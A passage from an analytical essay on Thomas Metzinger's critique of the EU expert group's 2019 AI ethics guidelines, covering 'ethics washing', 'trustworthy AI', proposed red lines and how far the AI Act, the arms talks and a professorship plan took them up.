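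Molavi Vasse’i concludes that codes of ethics have almost no effect, citing an experiment in which researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas from their work. Some participants had seen the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and others had not. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' answers. One experiment with written scenarios and one code is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. If the conclusion is right, though, it counts against voluntary red lines as much as against voluntary checklists.

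Red lines would have been useful mainly for political reasons, because legislators would have found it difficult to dismiss a clear list from 52 experts, half of them from industry. Metzinger and Smuha disagree less on this point than they appear to. Metzinger writes in his Tagesspiegel article that, realistically, only the next Commission could now draw up convincing red lines. Smuha also assigns binding rules to the policy process that followed the guidelines. They disagree about whether the guidelines had helped or delayed that process.

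A European ban could also lead companies to move their AI work to regions with lower standards. Metzinger's slides include a warning from another EU advisory body about this "ethics shopping". He therefore wanted the guidelines to be the first draft of a global agreement that would include China and the United States. Until such an agreement exists, supporting a red line means assuming that companies will not move, or that the ban is worth having even if they do.

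### Whether a machine can be trustworthy

Metzinger called the guiding idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. The usual reasoning is that trusting people means counting on their goodwill or sense of obligation, so they can betray us. A lift can break down but can't betray anyone, so "reliable" would be the better word for it. He also concluded that an untrustworthy company or government that gets hold of good, robust AI will only become better at behaving unethically.

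The group had heard the objection during the consultation and, as Smuha points out, responded by adding a paragraph that extends the term to "all actors and processes" involved in a system throughout its life. On this reading, a trustworthy hospital AI is one whose developers, managers and doctors deserve trust, and whose software works. This largely concedes the philosophical point. It also deals with the dishonest company, at least on paper, because the group required AI to be lawful and ethical as well as robust, so good software used unlawfully or unethically would not qualify.

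The reply is weaker in practice. Companies fill in the assessment list themselves, so a dishonest company would be vouching for its own honesty. The short label "trustworthy AI" also makes it easy for people to forget the longer definition and attach the word "trustworthy" to a product, as they would a safety sticker.

In *The trustification of AI*, Bareis distinguishes four dimensions of trustworthy AI: how users experience a system almost as another person, the network of people and companies behind it, the role of governance, and the stories that politicians and firms tell about it. Metzinger's conceptual objection applies to the first dimension, while the group's added paragraph is about the second, so they partly address different issues.

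Metzinger thought that talk of trustworthy AI was really about developing future markets, with ethics debates as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". Stamboliev and Christiaens quote passages that support the claim about markets, including one in which the expert group says it wants AI producers to gain a competitive advantage from trustworthiness. But the group stated this aim openly, and there is nothing improper about hoping that trustworthy products will sell. Whether the ethics was decoration depends on what happens when trustworthiness costs money, and the group said little about that.

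Stamboliev and Christiaens explain the vagueness of "trustworthy AI" more generously. They call it an "empty signifier", a term whose meaning political allies leave open so that each can read their own aims into it. Engineers can take it to mean "robust", for example, and ethicists "ethical". They suggest that the coalition would not have held together without such a term.

### Whether the charge is unfair to ethics

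The term "ethics washing" was in use before Metzinger took it up. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, an early source written partly to protect ethics, Wagner (2018) argues that companies and governments often treat ethical debate as an easy alternative to regulation, and that this risks both limiting fundamental rights and undervaluing ethics. Accusations of ethics washing could also lead people to undervalue ethics. If every voluntary code looks like a trick, ethicists have little reason to help write one, and companies lose little by ignoring it.

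Stamboliev and Christiaens reject the view that AI ethics is useless. They point out that industry needs ethicists' approval to make its products seem legitimate, which gives ethicists some bargaining power. They recommend using this power more openly, by contesting what industry means by "trustworthy". Metzinger did something like this when he signed the guidelines and then attacked them in the press, though he might have had more influence if he had threatened not to sign.

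Metzinger objected to who ran the debate, but he did not want less ethics. In his slides he asks for a new generation of experts in applied AI ethics, and proposes that 12.5% of "the investment" go to a European ethics hub and a teaching network across all European universities. However, he made this case as the representative of the universities' association, and universities would have received much of the money.

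Moving the debate to universities would not have freed it from industry's influence. Magnus Rattray, a data scientist from Manchester who spoke at the same conference in Paris, shared Metzinger's worry and told Times Higher Education that he would rather see big technology companies pay tax and governments fund the research centres. Rattray was involved with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI. Asked about corporate money there, he said the companies funded only their own projects, but held so much data that it was hard to imagine such an institute working without them.

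## What became of his proposals in EU policy, EU law and arms talks

In its second report, the Policy and Investment Recommendations of 26 June 2019, published eleven weeks after the guidelines, the expert group returned to all four uses that Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted to prohibit and asked for a ban on one of them. The AI Act later covered three of the four in some form, but it leaves out autonomous weapons. Metzinger's plan for the universities came to nothing.

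### What the group asked for in June 2019

ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by a Dutch organisation whose founders contributed to the report, lists "Ban AI enabled mass scale scoring of individuals" first among the most eye-catching proposals.

The group was less restrictive on surveillance. VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019) quotes it telling governments to refrain from "disproportionate and mass surveillance" and warning that a pervasive system would be "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels". The group wanted to protect people from "unjustified" tracking and identification, which would still let police do both when they had a justification. According to *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), it also wanted to counter commercial surveillance, including surveillance through nominally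 free services.

The passage on weapons is weaker still. ALLAI's summary uses the words "monitor and restrict". COMECE, which represents Catholic bishops in Brussels, adds in *Will the EU face AI’s ethical, legal and political challenges?* that the group invited scientists to join the debate on a possible moratorium on offensive systems. The group did not call outright for a moratorium, which would only be a pause. Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* reported that the experts "speak out against" lethal weapons, which makes the text sound firmer than it is.

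The proposal on covert AI fared better. In April the group wrote only that people should always know when they are dealing with an AI. JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019) reports that the group later recommended "mandatory self-identification", which would require whoever deployed a system to disclose that it was not human.

Of the four, only scoring got the kind of red line that had been dropped from the guidelines, and its scope was unclear. *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts*, a report by the technology site The Verge that Access Now republished, asked whether the ban would cover insurers, lenders and social media platforms.

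The phrase "red lines" also reappeared in the group's policy recommendations. Hasselbalch (2019), in *EU High Level Expert Group on AI launches policy recommendations*, quotes recommendation 29.3, which calls for a standing dialogue with affected people and organisations to "define red lines" and discuss uses of AI that might cause unacceptable harm. The group had given Metzinger and Bergmann this job the previous November and was now asking others to start on it.

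Gry Hasselbalch, a member of the group who co-founded the Danish think tank DataEthics, writes that she never worried much about whether the guidelines used the term "red lines" or "critical concerns", as long as they included the uses in question. She thought these uses needed regulation more than ethical advice, and she raised all of them again for the second report. The ban on scoring supports her view, since the proposal was stronger than it had been in April, but the passages on surveillance and weapons support Metzinger, because they still allow a government to weigh benefits against harms. Hasselbalch had also argued against mentioning artificial consciousness, so Dignum and Floridi were not alone in opposing it.

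In Access Now's *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, group member Fanny Hidvégi welcomed the ban on scoring but said that Europe needed "clarity on safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms" more than a faster spread of AI. Ní Cheallacháin writes in *An EU Approach to AI* that the group had warned against "prescriptive regulation" because it feared that such rules would hurt innovation. Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, objects that the group hardly acknowledged who holds power over data and computing infrastructure, a problem that a list of banned uses would not have solved either.

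### The White Paper and the "fig leaf"

Ursula von der Leyen, who became president of the Commission in December 2019, had promised to propose AI legislation within her first hundred days. On 19 February 2020, the Commission instead published a White Paper, a discussion document that precedes a law. A draft leaked in January had raised the idea of a moratorium of up to five years on facial recognition in public spaces. The published version called only for a "broad European debate", MIT Technology Review reported. The magazine also quoted Michael Veale, a digital policy lecturer at University College London, as saying that the Commission often takes more extreme positions in early drafts as a tactic. If he is right, the moratorium may never have been a serious plan.

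Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, replied in April 2020 with *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They most liked the proposal to check AI systems before they go on sale in Europe, because it encourages developers to think about ethics while they are still building. They also welcomed the attention to climate policy and to "mental safety risks", which they took to include the way Facebook profits from its users' anger. They called the continued emphasis on trustworthiness laudable, although Metzinger had dismissed the concept as nonsense a year earlier and both men repeated the objection in the article.

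Metzinger and Coeckelbergh mainly criticised how the Commission divided AI into high-risk and other uses. Under the White Paper, the strict rules would generally apply only if a system was used in a risky sector, such as healthcare or transport, and in a risky way. A hospital's diagnostic software would qualify, but its appointment calendar normally would not. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh replied that software moves between sectors and that its risks change over time. They warned that the distinction might become a "Trojan horse", because anything without the high-risk label could enter Europe unchecked. They suspected the Commission of being tough on health and mobility while leaving the private sector alone.

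They were right to object to judging risk by sector, since a program that ranks people can do similar damage in a bank and in a hospital. The Commission had partly foreseen this and proposed to treat recruitment software and remote biometric identification as high-risk in any sector. Their objection to having only two levels of risk is harder to act on, because any law that spares harmless software has to draw a boundary somewhere. The AI Act later dropped the sector test and instead lists particular uses, a few of which it bans.

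The two philosophers were angriest about how the Commission had treated the group. It had published the White Paper without waiting for the group's last reports or sending members a copy, so they read about it in the press. The two concluded that the few ethicists among the 52 members had been "nothing but a fig leaf". The Commission says the group's work was "central" to its approach and that the group's recommendations served as a resource for the White Paper. Both accounts can be true, because officials can use a group's reports without consulting its members.

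### The AI Act beside the original list

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Unlike the guidelines, the Act would be binding, and it would prohibit a short list of practices, including social scoring by public authorities. The European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had called for a ban on such scoring in December 2020. Parliament and the member states then negotiated for more than two years, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

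| Use on the 2018 list | What the AI Act requires | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | A ban, for public and private bodies | Scores that are justified, proportionate and used in the context the data came from |
| Facial identification | A ban on live identification by police in public spaces, with exceptions | Searches of recorded footage, under conditions; unlocking a phone |
| Covert AI | A duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system | Silence where this is obvious, and some police uses |
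| Research on autonomous weapons | Nothing; the Act excludes military uses | Everything, as far as this law is concerned |

The ban on scoring comes closest to what Metzinger wanted. It covers systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to people being treated badly in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did. Either condition is enough, whereas the guidelines had joined similar conditions with "and". In the 2021 proposal, the ban applied only to public authorities. Its later extension to companies matches a change the expert group had made in April 2019.

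The second condition is not strictly a red line, however, because proportionality is a matter of balance and an agency can argue that its scheme is fair. The first condition is firmer, and it also answers part of The Verge's question about insurers. In its guidance of 4 February 2025, the Commission gives the example of an insurer that raises the price of life insurance based on unrelated spending data from a bank, which it treats as prohibited. The guidance is not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the bans mean.

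The rule on identification has more holes. Police may not use AI to identify people live in public spaces unless this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes

National law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it first. So a city could not run permanent live identification on everyone in its railway stations to catch thieves. But its police could record the crowd and search the footage later for a suspect, because the Act classes such later searches as high-risk but does not forbid them. The ban also does not cover private companies, though data protection law restricts them.

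In other respects, the Act goes further than the labels on the 2018 list. It forbids companies to build face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. It also bans software that infers emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

The rule on covert AI requires developers to design systems so that people learn they are dealing with a machine no later than the first interaction. This closes the loophole in the guidelines that let a telephone service wait until a caller asked. The rule requires disclosure rather than imposing a ban, but the effect is much the same because a system can't operate covertly if people must be told it is a machine.

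The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the disclosure duty since 2 August 2026. Since August 2025, a company that breaks one of the bans has risked a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Many member states missed the deadline for naming the authorities that would impose these fines, and no penalty was publicly known in the first months. The 2026 revision of the Act mainly postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It kept the bans on scoring and live identification and added one on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent or depicts child sexual abuse.

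The Act also addresses some of the disputed long-term risks. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, mentions loss of control and models that copy themselves or train other models. This is close to the self-improving AI scenario that the group had cut to a footnote. The Act has no provision on artificial consciousness or machine suffering.

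### Weapons and the arms lobby

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion covers weapons as well as facial recognition or scoring that an intelligence service uses purely for national security, so the Act only partly addresses two of Metzinger's other red lines.

In the 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, Metzinger complained that the draft Act dismissed the subject of weapons in a single sentence. Asked how this had come about, he said he thought it was a success for the arms lobby. He and Coeckelbergh had raised the same suspicion as a question a year earlier. He may have known more than he said, but in the interview he gave no evidence for the claim. He named no company, meeting or document, and went on to talk about how powerless politicians are against business in general.

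The EU treaties offer a simpler explanation. Finabel (2026), a body that promotes cooperation between European armies, gives the official reasoning that national security remains the responsibility of the member states and that international law is the better place for rules on the use of force. The Act is also largely a law about products on the single market, so it is poorly suited to disarmament rules. This explains the draft Act better than the White Paper, which was a discussion document that needed no legal basis and could have mentioned the problem. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh had a fair point about the White Paper, because the European Parliament had voted by 566 to 47 for talks on a ban and the Commission could at least have responded.

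The EU did adopt one limit on research shortly before the interview. The April 2021 regulation that set up the European Defence Fund bars the EU from funding the development of lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without the possibility of meaningful human control. The regulation exempts defensive systems and countermeasures, and governments may still spend their own money on such weapons. Within its scope, however, the limit is binding and cannot be weighed against other interests, which suggests that the arms lobby did not get everything it wanted.

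A wider ban depends on the United Nations. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mostly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The current expert group there is meant to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. It works by consensus, as the Commission's expert group did, but the members who can object include Russia and the United States. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but none exists. The Geneva group's mandate runs out at the end of the year. *Towards Multilateral Policy on AWS* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, calls that date a "critical juncture".

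Many governments favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Its effect depends heavily on how these weapons are defined. In its 2026 yearbook, SIPRI describes them as systems that, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A ship's missile defence system may fit that description even though the crew has decided where, when and against what it can fire. The two-tier approach could keep such a system legal but regulated, and would ban a drone that hunts people across a city on its own. In a 2025 study, SIPRI found that national positions are more nuanced than the public debate, which can look like a simple choice for or against a treaty.

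Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armies are adopting military AI faster than anyone can test it, so it is being tested on the battlefield. It adds that AI now helps plan and carry out attacks at a speed that can make meaningful precautions impossible. Many of these systems recommend targets to a human and would not count as autonomous weapons, so even the 2018 red line would not have covered them.

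The idea of red lines has also spread beyond Brussels. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that should never be allowed. Governments have not reached such an agreement. The call's examples include lethal autonomous weapons, social scoring, mass surveillance and machines that pass themselves off as human, which is nearly the same list as in 2018. The signatories may not have taken it from Metzinger, since these worries were already familiar when he joined the group.

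### The professorships

Metzinger's other large proposal was to spend 12.5% of investment on an ethics hub and a teaching network. According to Times Higher Education, he told university leaders in Paris that this was meant to take AI ethics "out of the hands of the industry". He had not specified in his slides which investment he meant. The EU was aiming for at least €20 billion a year from public and private sources together, and 12.5% of that would be €2.5 billion, far more than a teaching network could use. He presumably meant the EU's own, much smaller contribution.

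By April 2020 the plan had become 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university. At €150,000 a year each, including some support staff, they would cost about €108 million a year. The professors would also organise public debates and teach students from other subjects.

It is less clear whether the expert group ever adopted this plan. In the 2020 article, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh write that the group proposed the 720 chairs in its investment and policy recommendations, and that the Commission ignored them. In the 2021 interview, however, Metzinger gives the professorships as an example of the many proposals he could not get into the papers the group adopted, and then complains that the draft Act ignored these posts. His complaint about the Act is a little unfair, since a law on the safety of AI systems would not normally create university posts.

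Hasselbalch's article, published on the same day as the recommendations, supports a more modest version. She quotes recommendation 16.6, which asks for a "cross-cutting network focused on Trustworthy AI" across universities and research institutions. That resembles the network in Metzinger's slides, but the quoted sentence doesn't mention chairs or a number. ALLAI and Ní Cheallacháin don't mention 720 professorships in their summaries either, though an item of that size would have been easy to notice. Perhaps the group accepted the idea only in outline, and the 2020 article credited the whole group with the detailed version.

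Hasselbalch also had a reason to prefer the outline. She supported a network because a single centre for ethics could concentrate influence as well as money. She also wanted it to include lawyers, engineers and social scientists, because ethics was "not exclusively a philosopher's task". Metzinger wanted to spread his chairs across the whole continent, which would have met her first concern, but they would have met the second only if universities had appointed people from outside philosophy. The EU never set up the programme.
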